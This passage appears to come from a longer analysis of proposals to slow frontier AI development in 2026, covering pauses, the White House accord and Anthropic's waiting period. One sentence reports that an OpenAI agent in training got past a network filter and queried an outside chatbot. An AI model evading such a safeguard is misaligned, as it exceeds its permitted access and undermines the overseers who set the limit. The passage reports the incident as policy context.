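Katzke and Futerman call this situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose a state assigns a value of 1 to mutual restraint, 0 to holding back while its rival races, and 0.34 to racing, whatever its rival does. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 34% likely to do the same. If it had a 90% chance of passing each of the three tests, racing would be worth 0.73, and it would need to be more than 73% sure that its rival would hold back. Inspections can provide some of that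 confidence, and evidence about the dangers lowers the amount needed.

Inspectors would have to tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary work on AI. Katzke and Futerman expected this to be easy because they thought such a project would be separate from civilian applications and the wider economy. That separation has become less likely since 2024, because the companies closest to automating AI research also sell coding assistants and use many of the same chips and models for both. An inspector who counted chips could put a limit on a project's size but could not easily determine its purpose.

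### Slowing development

Evaluators, regulators and diplomats all need more than three months, so several researchers and companies have proposed lengthening the takeoff. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published an essay with the same title in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

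Amodei proposed checkpoints rather than a stop to development, according to NDTV Profit. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing it further or releasing it. After METR's report in November, the AI Futures Project went further and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, as thezvi recounts.

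#### The pauses and the White House accord

OpenAI had already paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Yet by late November OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that matched Anthropic's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pauses show that a leading company can stop, but either they delayed OpenAI's progress by weeks at most or the company made up the lost time.

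On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might find that a company was moving too fast, but the company would decide what to do about it.

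#### Anthropic's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law on 30 November and described what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

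Under Amodei's most specific proposal, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The company could still use the model for safety work during that time, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the level of AI he fears. Anthropic's rule would then add 14 days for each generation, or only twelve weeks in total.

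The next table uses his six generations and adds an invented rate of progress. The first generation takes three months to develop, and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

| Wait before each generation | Time to complete six generations | Time from the fifth to the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 3 days |
| 14 days | 9 months | 17 days |
| 60 days | 18 months | 2 months |
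| 90 days | 2 years | 3 months |

Without a wait for each model, people have almost no time to study the later models, which are the most dangerous. A fixed wait gives them as much time with the fifth model as with the first, so even a short wait has more effect near the end of the takeoff than it does now. A wait of 90 days turns a sudden takeoff into a gradual one.

These figures probably overstate the effect, because researchers can keep using older models during the wait. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable". And safety research can itself improve capabilities. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. A regulator would have to keep companies from getting around the rule in these ways without stopping the safety work that justifies the wait.

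On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which raises a similar measurement problem. UA.News reports that OpenAI suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI also did not say what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

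#### Companies and countries that don't slow down

Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If only the most worried company slows down, a less worried one takes the lead, and the takeoff lasts hardly any longer. Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, and according to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

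A law could bind every American company but not Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and most of the measured lags are between four and seven months. The United States could therefore slow down for several months without losing its lead, but probably not for two years. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants to combine the law with controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, because these could lengthen the lead. He also wants talks with China, but warns, according to NDTV Profit, that any agreement would have to deal with secret violations. Tighter export controls could make China less willing to sign one.

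Critics also distrust the companies' motives. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic calls for caution while racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, is quoted by Freedom Bunker as saying that rules for companies with armies of lawyers would let the present leaders write the rules and keep others out. He adds that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Amodei would apply the law only to developers at or near the frontier, which partly answers the criticism about keeping others out, but he leaves regulators to decide which developers those are. The criticism about officials is harder to answer, because a government that can stop every laboratory but its own would be well placed for the kind of coup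 that Davidson and colleagues describe.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes a slowdown. In September he told CBS that the United States should develop AI as quickly as possible, but without releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. Only weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it would lose sales if companies trained fewer models.

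Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that everyone in the United States should be free to build with AI, and that open models help make this possible, as Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei* reports. This resembles OpenAI's 2015 argument and has the same weakness if the takeoff is sudden. Huang also argued for selling less advanced chips to China. Such sales could shorten the American lead and so leave less time for a slowdown.

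Trump has rejected calls to slow down, and he has tied much of his economic record to the growth of AI. According to The American Conservative's *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang*, Trump wrote during Huang's testimony that he did not want to preside over a "Financial Collapse". Amodei's waiting period was still only a proposal in early December. It would need an act of Congress, where the Democrats will have a majority from January, but Trump could veto it. Anthropic's own 14-day rule was an experiment that the company could end at any time.
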